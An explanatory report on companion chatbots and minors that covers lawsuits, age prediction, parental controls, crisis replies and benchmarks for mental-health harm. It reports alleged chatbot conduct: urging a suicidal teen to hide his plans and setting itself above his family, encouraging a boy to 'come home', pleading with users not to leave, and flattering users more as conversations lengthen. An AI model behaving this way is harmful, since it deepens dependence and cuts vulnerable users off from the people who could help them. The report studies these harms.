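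A company's policy change can create a natural experiment. Character.AI began restricting open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025. Suppose loneliness fell by three points among its 17-year-old users over the following months and by one point among 18-year-old users. If nothing else differed between the groups, the restriction would account for about two points of the younger group's drop. Researchers who have no data from before the change could instead recruit 17-year-olds now and follow them past their 18th birthday, when they gain access. But some teenagers lie about their age or move to another chatbot, and people often leave school or home around the time they turn 18.

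*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) takes a related approach, using social media data to look for changes in what companion users write. This method is inexpensive and puts nobody at risk, but researchers applying it to minors would again have to guess which users are minors.

Better panel studies, which follow the same people over time, are probably the most urgent need. Nagata and colleagues want studies that use data from devices as well as questionnaires, so that researchers can tell chatting at bedtime from chatting during school hours. The study of Character.AI users by Zhang and colleagues is a model for following companion users, but it lost 63% of its participants in about a year. Huang and colleagues, who worked through schools, lost only 24% in about half that time.

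A school-based panel could also follow teenagers who quit. Of the 439 adults whom Zhang and colleagues reached again, 108 had stopped using chatbots altogether. If a similar share of heavy teenage users lose interest within a year without lasting damage, the accounts of compulsive use on Reddit may mostly describe a temporary problem. But teenagers who have lost their friends by the time they quit could continue to suffer harm afterward.

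## Deaths, lawsuits and what they can prove

Without experimental trials on minors, much of the public argument about companion chatbots rests on individual deaths. Lawsuits document a few of them in unusual detail, but courts have decided very little. According to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a summary of the court records, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by 25 October 2026, and none seems to have done so since.

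### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, its two founders and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the main ruling in the case, from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, sets out her allegations. Sewell began using the app in April 2023 and mostly talked to characters from *Game of Thrones*, some of which exchanged romantic and sexual messages with him. He grew withdrawn, quit the basketball team, and wrote in his journal that he couldn't go a day without one of the characters. His therapist didn't know about the app and blamed social media. In his last exchange with the character, he asked what it would think if he could come home right now, and it urged him to.

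If these allegations are true, Sewell's case closely fits the definition of emotional dependence. The last exchange also shows how hard it can be for software to spot a crisis, because nothing in it mentions death.

Character Technologies argued that its app is a service, not a product, and that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's output because users have a right to receive it. In its motion, which the think tank AEI quotes, the company said that courts have consistently dismissed claims over allegedly harmful speech, even when a minor had died by suicide. Google argued that it neither made nor distributed the app.

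In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the rest proceed. A judge at this stage has to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so she decided only whether they would amount to a legal claim and made no finding on whether they were true.

Conway treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Her examples of alleged design problems included the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, while she counted a character's remarks about suicide as content. It isn't obvious which category sycophancy belongs in. Users see it only in what the chatbot writes, but it comes largely from training and can affect every conversation, so a plaintiff could reasonably call it a design defect.

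Conway left the free speech question open. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output is speech at this stage, because the defendants hadn't explained why words strung together by a language model should count. She also found that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control, which was enough to give them a duty of care.

No higher court reviewed these rulings. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and on 15 October 2026 the family dismissed the case permanently, as Moen reports. Three other families' suits against the company ended the same way that month. The terms of Garcia's settlement aren't on the public docket, and companies settle weak claims as well as strong ones, so the settlement is poor evidence of what caused Sewell's death.

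Character.AI had filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy three days before the dismissal. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company cites "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and says it will close the platform if it can't find a suitable buyer. The lawsuits probably contributed, but the company didn't say how much.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. In *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), his parents allege that he started using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and was spending nearly four hours a day on it by March. They allege that the chatbot gave him information about suicide methods and set itself above his family, telling him that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see". When he wrote that he wanted someone to find out and try to stop him, it allegedly urged him to keep his plans hidden.

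The parents also allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to over 20 a week by April. Even so, they say, OpenAI never ended a conversation or alerted them.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its court filing, the company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot he had experienced suicidal thoughts for several years before using it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). The company added that he had described repeatedly reaching out to people he trusted (MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine*, 2025). It also argues that Adam misused the product (LexisNexis' *OpenAI defends ChatGPT in lawsuit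 over U.S. teen’s death*).

The two accounts are more compatible than they sound. Suppose ChatGPT directed Adam to help 100 times, each time in reply to a different flagged message. The share of flagged messages that got such a reply would be:

100 ÷ 377 ≈ 27%

ChatGPT could therefore have urged Adam to get help more than 100 times and still not done so after most of his worrying messages. But one suggestion might have covered a whole conversation with many flagged messages. The parents' most striking number is also ambiguous. They say ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did, but some of these mentions were presumably attempts to get him help.

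The full transcripts could resolve much of this. OpenAI says that the parents quoted from them selectively and that it has given them to the court under seal, so outsiders can't check either side's reading.

### More families sue OpenAI

In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, including the Raines' (National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026)). Coordination lets one court manage the cases together but doesn't decide who is right. Most of the plaintiffs' cases don't concern minors. Of the eight that their lawyers described in the motion for coordination, five involve deaths, and only two involve someone under 18: Adam Raine and a 17-year-old (The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026)).

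The law group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits on 16 October 2026. One concerns Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15. His family's lawyers say he had no history of mental health problems, and that over three months ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. They also say a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. The plaintiffs in the other two suits, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say ChatGPT caused them to develop psychosis, from which they are recovering.

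If the lawyers are right about Mathias's history, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that he was already at risk, as it does about Adam. But the lawyers published their account before OpenAI had a chance to answer it in court. Teenagers can also hide distress from their families, so Mathias may have had problems that his family didn't know about.

### What the states argue

At least ten states have sued OpenAI. Moen reports that Florida sued in June 2026. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that these eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they shouldn't count as eight independent investigations. Oregon sued on 17 November, seeking stronger safeguards and at least $2 billion (OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly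 endangers teens* (2026)).

The eight states accuse OpenAI of breaking consumer-protection laws by harming children and misleading the public about ChatGPT's safety. They say the chatbot earns trust by seeming agreeable and compassionate, then reinforces delusions and coaches some users to harm themselves or others. Arizona adds that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents. *'OpenAI is hurting kids'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the states also allege a public nuisance and want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Their complaints also cover issues beyond companionship, including dangerous medical advice and AI agents that hacked other companies.

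This approach avoids some of the difficulty of proving what caused a death, because a state alleging deception generally has to show that a company's claims were likely to mislead consumers, not that ChatGPT caused a particular death. But a state that wants billions of dollars in damages for harm to its residents will presumably need evidence of how common that harm is, which the research on minors doesn't provide.

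OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and that ChatGPT has age-specific protections that many rivals lack. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), all of the allegations may predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states say it's far from clear that the current version is any safer. Even if it is, OpenAI may still have broken the law earlier.

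### Allegations about testing before release

Several of these cases are partly about what companies did before launch. Adam's parents allege that OpenAI moved up the release of GPT-4o to 13 May 2024 to beat a Google event by a day, and squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. They say Altman overruled staff who wanted more time to look for ways the model could cause harm. They quote an employee as saying, "We basically failed at the process."

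The most specific evidence from Adam's parents is a pair of test scores. GPT-4o scored 100% on avoiding self-harm instructions in single-prompt tests, but 73.5% when OpenAI later ran a multi-turn test. The parents infer that OpenAI had tested the model almost entirely with single prompts before release, and so missed how it behaved in the long conversations it encouraged.

That is plausible, but it rests on the system card for GPT-5, a later model, not on internal records from 2024. The multi-turn test may also have used harder prompts, in which case conversation length would explain only part of the drop. Testers often choose difficult cases on purpose, so the score does not mean that ChatGPT gave harmful instructions in a quarter of real conversations about suicide. It does suggest that a perfect score on single prompts is weak evidence of safety.

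More testing time might not have prevented the alleged harm. The team whose testing was allegedly cut short evaluated catastrophic risks, and a few more weeks of that work might have revealed nothing about attachment. The self-harm scores don't measure attachment either. A model could refuse every request for self-harm instructions and still tell a teenager that only it understands him. Adam started using ChatGPT regularly four months after launch, so OpenAI also had those months to run further tests on the released model.

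Garcia alleges in her lawsuit that Google refused to release an earlier chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. Some employees had worried that people would "ascribe too much meaning to the text". Two of LaMDA's developers then left and founded Character Technologies, which released its own chatbot about a year later. If this is right, Google's caution delayed the product but didn't keep a similar one from reaching minors.

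Conway ruled that these allegations could support an inference that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that she couldn't yet consider evidence of anything Google had done to fix the problems. Because the case settled, no jury will weigh that evidence.

The states' theory applies more directly to testing. They allege that OpenAI led people to believe ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing when it doesn't. If these cases reach trial, the company's internal test records could become central evidence. But a company could also reduce its risk of a deception claim by saying less about its testing, so a win for the states wouldn't necessarily lead to better tests.

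### Ruling out coincidence

When most teenagers use chatbots, some of those who die by suicide will have used one, even if chatbots are harmless. Suppose that 1,000 teenagers die by suicide, that they had used chatbots at the rates in Pew's survey (64% for any use, 12% for emotional support or advice), and that the chatbots had no effect on them:

0.64 × 1,000 = 640 had used a chatbot

0.12 × 1,000 = 120 had gone to one for emotional support

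The second number is probably higher in reality, since distressed teenagers seem more likely to seek support from chatbots. A hundred grieving families could easily find emotional conversations with a chatbot on their child's phone even if chatbots had caused none of the deaths.

Chat logs are much better evidence than the fact that a teenager used a chatbot, because they show what each of them wrote and in what order. If ChatGPT urged a suicidal 16-year-old to hide his plans from people who might have stopped him, that was a serious failure whether or not it changed the outcome. A lab could give a new model the earlier part of the conversation and check whether it replies better, without first settling what caused the death.

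Logs and internal records can also show what a company could have known. The alleged flags on Adam's messages suggest that software could detect much of his distress, and ChatGPT's memory allegedly recorded that he was 16. But a score in a database doesn't prove that any employee knew he was in danger. The software also made mistakes, and allegedly gave a self-harm score of 0% to a crucial image that Adam uploaded on his last night.

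### Whether the death would have happened anyway

Adam's parents allege that the design of ChatGPT was a "substantial factor" in his death. A substantial factor doesn't have to be the only cause, so they could win even if he was already at high risk. But under California's usual rule, conduct isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. A jury would therefore have to decide what Adam would have done if ChatGPT had answered differently, or if he had never used it.

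His earlier suicidal thoughts make it more likely that he would have died anyway, but they are far from proof, because most people who have such thoughts don't die by suicide. His alleged wish for someone to stop him suggests that he was still undecided, and that a reply urging him to tell his mother that night might have prevented his death. The transcript can make either possibility more convincing, but it can't show what would have happened if ChatGPT had replied differently.

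Lawsuits also can't show how often chatbots contribute to deaths. They may miss many cases, because a family has to find the conversations first. Adam's parents say they learned of ChatGPT's role only by searching his devices. Lawsuits also leave out any teenager who survived because a chatbot persuaded them to get help. To estimate the overall effect, researchers would need to compare the chat histories of all the teenagers who died by suicide in some region with those of similarly distressed teenagers who survived.

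## Age limits, parental controls and crisis messages, and where they fall short

Chatbot companies have added many protections for minors since Megan Garcia sued in October 2024. Some keep minors out of companion chat altogether, some give them a more restrained chatbot, and some alert a parent or suggest a crisis line when a conversation turns dangerous. The companies have published very little on whether these protections make minors safer. Most of the protections also work only if the company can tell which users are minors.

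### Keeping minors out

Anthropic restricts its Claude app to adults and sets extra requirements for developers who build products for minors on its models, according to *Child AI Safety* (Mock and Parham, 2026), a post from the testing company Vals AI. Few teenagers seem to use Claude for company. *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) collected posts about AI companions from Reddit communities for teenagers. Of the 996 posts that named a platform, 3 named Claude and 279 named ChatGPT. But Claude is also less popular in general, so the age limit may explain little of the difference.

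A minimum age in the terms of service does little unless the company enforces it. Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats*, tested this on ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity, all of which bar children under 13 (Google makes an exception for accounts that a parent supervises). Their software posed as children aged 5 to 11, using age-appropriate spelling mistakes, and then asked each chatbot to guess the user's age. When the "child" had stated an age or school year, the guesses were right 93–99% of the time. When the "child" had given only hints, such as a favourite cartoon, accuracy rose from 19% to 42% as the hints accumulated. None of the five chatbots blocked a child it had identified.

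The audit ran in December 2025 and January 2026, while OpenAI was still introducing its age-prediction system. It covered only the chats themselves, so it would have missed any action a company took on an account later. Still, it shows that a chatbot could recognise that a user was nine years old and carry on as before.

Character.AI has taken the most drastic step. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November and, until then, limit them to two hours a day, with the limit shrinking over time (Fortune, 2025). Teenagers can still make videos and stories with the characters. One replacement format lets users choose how a plot develops, according to TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged*. The end of open-ended chat affected about two million of the app's 20 million users.

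The company said it was responding to regulators, safety experts and parents. In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), it mentioned concern about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". This concession matters because a teenager can become dependent on a chatbot that never writes anything a filter would catch.

But the ban protects only the minors the company identifies. Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026) write in *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* that it is easy to sign up with a false age and that young people still get in. Their evidence, which they call anecdotal, comes partly from TikTok, where young people share characters they have made, so it can't show how many get past the age check. Nobody seems to have published figures on how many minors stopped chatting after the ban or how they fared.

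### Estimating a user's age

OpenAI estimates users' ages from their behaviour. Its *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists some of the signals, including the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. If the system predicts that a user is under 18, it moves the account to a version called ChatGPT for Teens, even if the user gave an adult's date of birth. An adult wrongly flagged as under 18 can leave that version by submitting a selfie or a government ID to Persona, an outside verification company.

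Even a fairly accurate system makes a lot of mistakes at this scale. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a chatbot has 1,000,000 users and that 10% of them are minors. The system catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults:

| | Flagged as minors | Treated as adults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Adults | 45,000 | 855,000 | 900,000 |

The share of flagged users who are really adults is:

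45,000 ÷ (90,000 + 45,000) = 1/3

The system misses 10,000 minors. A third of the people it restricts are adults, because adults outnumber minors nine to one. The company could catch more minors by flagging people on weaker evidence, but it would restrict more adults, so it would need better signals of age to reduce both errors.

Missing a minor is a more serious error than wrongly flagging an adult as one. A flagged adult can fix the mistake with an ID, while a 14-year-old whom the system misses gets the adult product and has no reason to complain. This is a good argument for tolerating many false flags. But adults have to give up some privacy to correct them, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults stuck in teen mode resent having to prove their age.

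OpenAI has not said how accurate its age-prediction system was in testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*. The only public figure is from the Wall Street Journal, which reported that the system at one point mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time (Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*). ChatGPT has around 100 million teenage users a week, so at that rate the system would have missed about 12 million of them. OpenAI replied that its system meets industry standards and that no such system is foolproof. The error rate may have fallen since, and there is no public figure for how often the system mistakes adults for minors.

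It is hard to say whether a 12% error rate is acceptable. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026) reviews child-safety rules in the United States, Britain and the European Union and finds none that sets a permissible rate.

*Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) concludes that age estimation tends to be least accurate for teenagers and young adults, the people it most needs to tell apart. OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once Persona has verified it, so a 17-year-old who looks 20 in the selfie check could leave teen mode permanently.

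Apps built on another company's model may have even less information about a user's age. As *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (2026) points out, the chatbot often has only the current conversation, where clues such as mentions of exams or strict parents emerge gradually. The 42% accuracy that Figueira and colleagues measured suggests the model will often guess wrong. Labs that supply these models therefore have a strong reason to make them behave safely with users of unknown age.

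### A more restrained chatbot for teenagers

ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August 2026, is the most direct attempt to change the behaviours that encourage attachment. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the chatbot should not use romantic language with minors, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. An OpenAI executive told Engadget that it also shouldn't call itself a friend. To write these rules, staff looked for cues from a model that might make a teenager "kind of develop a relationship to it", in the words of OpenAI's head of child development (Ortutay, 2026, *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn't talk about sex or suicide*).

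The rules target roughly the relational style that most adolescents preferred in Kim and colleagues' experiment, so some teenagers will probably like the new version less. The rules don't remove every cause of attachment. The chatbot is still available at almost any hour unless someone sets quiet hours, and it may agree with users too readily. A model also doesn't always follow its instructions.

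OpenAI argues that teenagers will use AI whatever adults think, and that without a version with protections, they would use a less safe one. It also says the default settings should protect teenagers whose parents never use the parental controls. But Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, said in 2025 that social AI companions are not safe for children because companies design them to create attachment.

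Which of them is right depends partly on what a 15-year-old does after losing access. A ban is better if she spends more time with friends, but OpenAI has the stronger case if she moves to an app with no protections.

Meta blocks minors from AI Studio, Instagram's platform for user-created characters, according to 404 Media's *Instagram Is Blocking Minors from Accessing Chatbot Platform AI Studio*. The reporters used test accounts with stated birthdates that made them under 18, so they didn't show whether a minor could get around the block with a false birthdate. In July 2026, Meta also said it would alert parents when teenagers discuss self-harm with its own AI.

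### What parents can see

ChatGPT's parental controls work only if both the parent and the teenager opt in. The parent can then set quiet hours, when ChatGPT is unavailable, and change some other settings, but can't read the conversations. OpenAI alerts the parent in a few high-risk situations, such as possible self-harm, signs of an eating disorder, or violent threats that break its rules. Its employees review the flagged content before sending the alert, and aim to do so within an hour of the message.

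This process limits false alarms and protects some of the teenager's privacy, which might make teenagers more willing to link their accounts. It could also be too slow in an emergency, and it works only if the software flags the conversation. Testers for Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute received no alerts on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, though OpenAI disputes the group's findings.

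The biggest obstacle is probably that teenagers have to opt in. Most of the chatbot users in McBain and colleagues' later survey had told nobody that they sought mental health advice from a chatbot, and a teenager who hides her conversations has an obvious reason not to link her account. None of the alerts OpenAI has described covers emotional dependence, so a parent with a linked account might never learn that a child talks to ChatGPT for four hours a night.

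Parents and teenagers also notice different things. Berkane and colleagues compared 1,489 posts from teenagers' communities on Reddit with 139 from parents' communities, all written between January 2023 and July 2026. An AI model labelled the posts by theme, and the researchers checked a sample of its labels against their own.

| Theme | Teenagers' posts | Parents' posts |
|---|---|---|
| Use for emotional support or advice | 31% | 19% |
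| Romantic or sexual use | 25% | 36% |
| Sexual or age-inappropriate content as a risk | 6% | 47% |
| Attachment or dependence as a risk | 19% | 16% |
| Emotional support as a benefit | 27% | 5% |

Berkane and colleagues attribute the pattern to what parents can notice. Heavy use has signs outside the chat, such as a child awake at two in the morning, and a parent who looks through the log will notice a sexual message. A chat about a quarrel with a friend has no such signs and seems ordinary even to a parent who finds it. Parents most often described restricting access (39%), monitoring use (37%) or talking to the child about rules or risks (32%). Only 3% had used a chatbot with their child.

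This explanation is plausible, but parents tend to post on Reddit when something has alarmed them. A father who sees that his daughter asked ChatGPT how to make up with a friend may not think it worth a post. The parents' sample is also small (5% of it is seven posts), and some of the posts concern much younger children. The study is therefore some evidence that parents can't see emotional support, but it is better evidence that parents and teenagers describe AI companions differently.

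Different kinds of parental control might reveal different problems. Character.AI gives parents reports on activity and time spent, according to Australia's eSafety Commissioner, and these could help a parent spot compulsive use. An alert might reveal a crisis. But neither would show a parent that a lonely child has started taking every problem to a chatbot in short, unremarkable conversations. The child would have to say so, which is why Berkane and colleagues recommend talking with children over monitoring them more closely.

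They also conclude that content filters and age gates do not reduce the risk of attachment. That is right about filters but too strong about age gates, since Character.AI's ban stops every minor the company identifies from using open-ended chat.

### Break reminders and crisis lines

ChatGPT reminds users to take breaks, more often if they are teenagers. According to The Next Web, the teenagers' reminders also tell them that they are talking to an AI and can leave without replying. This could help someone who feels rude about leaving, but OpenAI does not seem to have published any evidence that the reminders shorten conversations. A user can dismiss a reminder in a second, so quiet hours, which shut the chatbot off, seem more likely to help a teenager who struggles to stop.

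Reminding users that they're talking to an AI probably has limits too, since some people in the posts Namvarpour and colleagues analysed already knew this and still felt guilty or bereaved.

Many chatbots point users in crisis to a helpline, but the quality of these replies varies a lot. When Mock and Parham compared several models, all recognised an explicit disclosure of suicidal thoughts. Some gave only a vague referral, while others asked about immediate danger and helped the adolescent reach a real person. Their post doesn't name the models or give any figures, so the finding is preliminary.

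A company can count how often its chatbot mentions a helpline, but that count is little evidence that anyone got help. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times. It would be more useful to know how many users contact a helpline after the chatbot mentions one, and whether more do so when it also asks a follow-up question. A company could test different replies and measure how many people tap the helpline link, though it usually couldn't see what happened on the call.

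Safeguards also tend to weaken as a conversation develops. Mock and Parham found that models often refused a direct request to act as a therapist or romantic partner, but refused less consistently when the role grew out of coaching, grief support or a fictional character. This is likely in part because a model bases each reply on the conversation so far. After 200 affectionate messages, another affectionate message is the natural continuation, and the safety instructions are a small part of the text. Software that checks one message at a time can also miss a message that looks harmless on its own but is alarming after the previous fifty.

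### Less guarded alternatives

A teenager who loses access to one chatbot can look for another. One person in the posts that Namvarpour and colleagues analysed copied conversations into a different account to continue with the same characters. Another couldn't bear to wait for a platform to come back and used an AI coding tool to build their own version. A third said they could recreate a character on another service but that it "would not feel like the same companion". Attachment to a particular companion may therefore discourage some people from moving.

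These safeguards are hardest to apply to downloadable models. Someone who runs one on a home computer can avoid age checks, parental alerts and crisis messages, and the company that released the model can't add them afterwards. Running a model this way takes more effort than installing an app, but AI coding tools have made it considerably easier.

These posts show that people do move to other apps, but not how many. Researchers with data from teenagers' phones could check whether use of other companion apps rose after Character.AI's ban in November 2025. If most of the two million users went to apps such as PolyBuzz, which had the worst result in the goodbye tests by De Freitas and colleagues, the ban may have done more harm than good.

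### Adults

Most of these protections end when a user turns 18. OpenAI moves an account out of ChatGPT for Teens on the user's 18th birthday if it has a verified date of birth. Turning 18 doesn't make a user less vulnerable, and many plaintiffs who say ChatGPT harmed them or their relatives are suing over harm to adults. When Character.AI announced its ban, Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported doubts that an age limit would address the wider harms.

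OpenAI presents age prediction partly as a way to "treat adults like adults". There are good reasons for this, since most adults can decide for themselves how to use a chatbot, and restricting everyone would insult many people to protect a few. But options meant for adults can also encourage dependence. OpenAI's council of eight experts on well-being and AI reportedly warned unanimously that erotic chats could make users unhealthily dependent on ChatGPT.

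Some safeguards could apply to everyone because adults would lose little from them. For example, companies could stop chatbots from pleading with users not to leave or pretending to suffer when they are away. This would protect the minors whom age prediction misses, without asking anyone for an ID.

### When a companion disappears

Restrictions can hurt the people who have become most attached. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's standard menu in August 2025, users objected so strongly that the company restored it for paying users. It later retired the model. One person in the posts that Namvarpour and colleagues analysed said their character "was dead" after a model update. Another had kept renewing a subscription because losing access felt unbearable.

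Distress of this kind doesn't prove that the company was wrong to act, because people often feel worse for a while after giving up something that was bad for them. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, adults who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely, although few of them had used it mainly for company. But sudden withdrawal could be dangerous for a small number of users. Berkane and colleagues describe someone who relied on a chatbot to hold back suicidal thoughts and asked during an outage how they were supposed to cope.

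Some teenagers in the Drexel posts wanted platforms to block sexual material and set sensible limits but keep the emotional and creative uses. Namvarpour and colleagues conclude from such accounts that young users need time to adjust and something else to turn to. Character.AI gave its teenage users about four weeks' notice and reduced their hours in stages, which seems kinder than an abrupt cut-off, though nobody appears to have compared the two. If the company now closes because it can't find a buyer, its adult users will lose their companions as well, and a bankrupt company may not be able to afford to wind the service down gradually.

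## How a chatbot can be tested for mental health harm

A company can test how its chatbot treats a lonely teenager by simulating one, rather than waiting for evidence from a lawsuit. These tests are cheap enough to repeat for every new model, and independent groups have run them on most of the leading chatbots. They are good evidence of what a chatbot does in a given situation, but much weaker evidence of how many people it will harm.

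### Choosing a harm and writing scenarios

"Mental health harm" is too vague to score, so testers have to define it as specific behaviour they can identify in a transcript. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu et al., 2026) starts from three principles: a chatbot should be upfront about not being human, protect relationships between people, and not prolong conversations for their own sake. It turns these into specific requirements, developed with advice from psychologists and trust-and-safety staff. For example, a chatbot shouldn't claim to have emotions, flatter users unprompted, or present itself as a replacement for human company.

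*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tests for good behaviour, such as encouraging healthy human relationships, as well as bad. This matters because a chatbot that refused to discuss feelings would avoid most of the bad behaviours but still be useless to a distressed 14-year-old.

The next step is to write scenarios, which specify who the user is, what they want and how much they reveal. Clinicians are especially useful because teenagers seldom describe their symptoms in one clear message. For Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), psychiatrists at Stanford drew on their experience of treating patients to write scenarios in which the signs of an illness emerge gradually.

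*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses six invented users based on a Singaporean study of suicide deaths and a standard list of warning signs. The six include a 13-year-old girl and a 17-year-old boy. Each user appears at two stages, first with suicidal thoughts but no plan and then with a plan, because a plan calls for a much more urgent response.

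*Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) covers the possibilities more systematically. It combines five vulnerabilities, such as depression and insecure attachment, with six things a user might want from a chatbot, such as reassurance or an exclusive bond, to create 30 user profiles. The profile closest to emotional dependence is an insecurely attached user who wants an exclusive bond.

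### From single replies to simulated users

The simplest kind of test scores single replies. Huang and colleagues built one from 969 opening messages in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They left 322 messages unchanged and had AI models rewrite the rest to make bad replies more likely. For each message, they checked only the requirements that at least one of three older models had broken, which gave 3,147 checks. Because an older model had already failed every check, a 30% failure rate doesn't mean that a model misbehaves in 30% of ordinary replies.

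A scripted conversation, in which the tester sends every model the same series of messages, can also reveal problems that develop over time, which a test of opening replies alone would miss. Huang and colleagues used 229 real conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply had been fine but a later one had not. In these longer conversations, the models' ranking mostly stayed the same, but Claude Opus 4.7 fell from fifth place to 11th and Claude Opus 4.6 from sixth to 14th. Both models flattered users and imitated casual human speech far more often as conversations got longer.

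A script can't respond to what the chatbot writes, however. If the chatbot urges a girl to talk to her mother, the scripted girl carries on as if it hadn't. A simulated user can argue, change the subject or take the advice. In ImpactBench, the process goes like this:

1. An AI model writes three scenarios for each behaviour, and a teenage and an adult version of each scenario.
2. A second model plays the user for up to six exchanges. It has private instructions to try to make the chatbot fail, and goals for particular moments, such as revealing an important fact in the third message.
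3. The chatbot sees only the user's messages and replies as it normally would.
4. A third model, the AI grader, reads the transcript and decides whether the behaviour occurred.

The goals in step 2 make the test more repeatable. When Archiwaranguprok and colleagues ran the same scenarios several times, pairs of conversations differed on 6% of the planned goals, compared with 19% when the simulated user had no such goals.

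Ten of the project's own experts rated 81% of a sample of conversations as somewhat or very realistic, and judged that the simulated user put significant or extreme pressure on the chatbot in 71% of them. The results therefore show how a chatbot behaves under pressure, and the failure rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

### A conversation in which every reply passes

Suppose a tester plays a 14-year-old who talks to a chatbot on four evenings. On Monday, she writes that nobody sat with her at lunch. The chatbot replies that this sounds lonely and asks what happened. On Wednesday, she mentions that she hasn't told her mother, who would make a fuss. The chatbot replies that she can decide when she is ready to talk about it.

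On Friday, a girl tells the chatbot that a classmate has invited her to the cinema, but she feels nervous about going. The chatbot replies that it's fine to say no when you need a quiet weekend. On Sunday, she writes that she stayed at home and would rather talk to the chatbot anyway. The chatbot says it's glad she got some rest and asks what she would like to talk about.

A grader who saw these replies one at a time would probably pass all four. Each sounds kind, and the chatbot never claims to love her, criticises her mother, asks her to keep a secret or ignores a danger. But over the week it missed three chances to steer her towards another person: her mother on Wednesday, the classmate on Friday, and the classmate again on Sunday, when she could still have suggested another film. It also helped her turn down the only invitation she had.

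To catch this, the scoring criteria have to cover the whole week. A grader could count the chances the chatbot had to encourage contact with other people and how many it used, which here would be none out of three. The test also has to preserve the chatbot's memory from one evening to the next. If each evening began with a blank chat, the chatbot's context on Sunday might not include the invitation.

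Weilnhammer and colleagues use the term "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop" for a pattern in which replies that would support most people reinforce whatever keeps a particular user unwell, and repetition makes the problem worse. In their example for insecure attachment, the user asks whether the chatbot really cares, gets strong reassurance, relies on it more, and asks again.

### Who does the scoring

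Most teams use an AI grader to score these conversations and ask experts to check a sample, because there are too many for clinicians to score. ImpactBench, for example, has 48,540.

In ImpactBench, the grader's verdict matched that of most experts in 83% of the cases they reviewed. Corrected for chance, the agreement was 0.67, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. This is better than it sounds, because on four criteria that several experts scored, pairs of experts agreed with each other only 44% to 73% of the time. The line between warm support and encouraging dependence is partly a matter of judgement, and a better grader wouldn't change that. However, external experts reviewed only 18 of the 809 criteria, so the grader's performance on the rest is unknown.

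AI graders are also somewhat inconsistent. When Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had their grader score the same 240 transcripts three times, it gave the same verdict all three times for 82.5% of them. Testers can reduce this problem by grading each transcript several times and taking the majority verdict.

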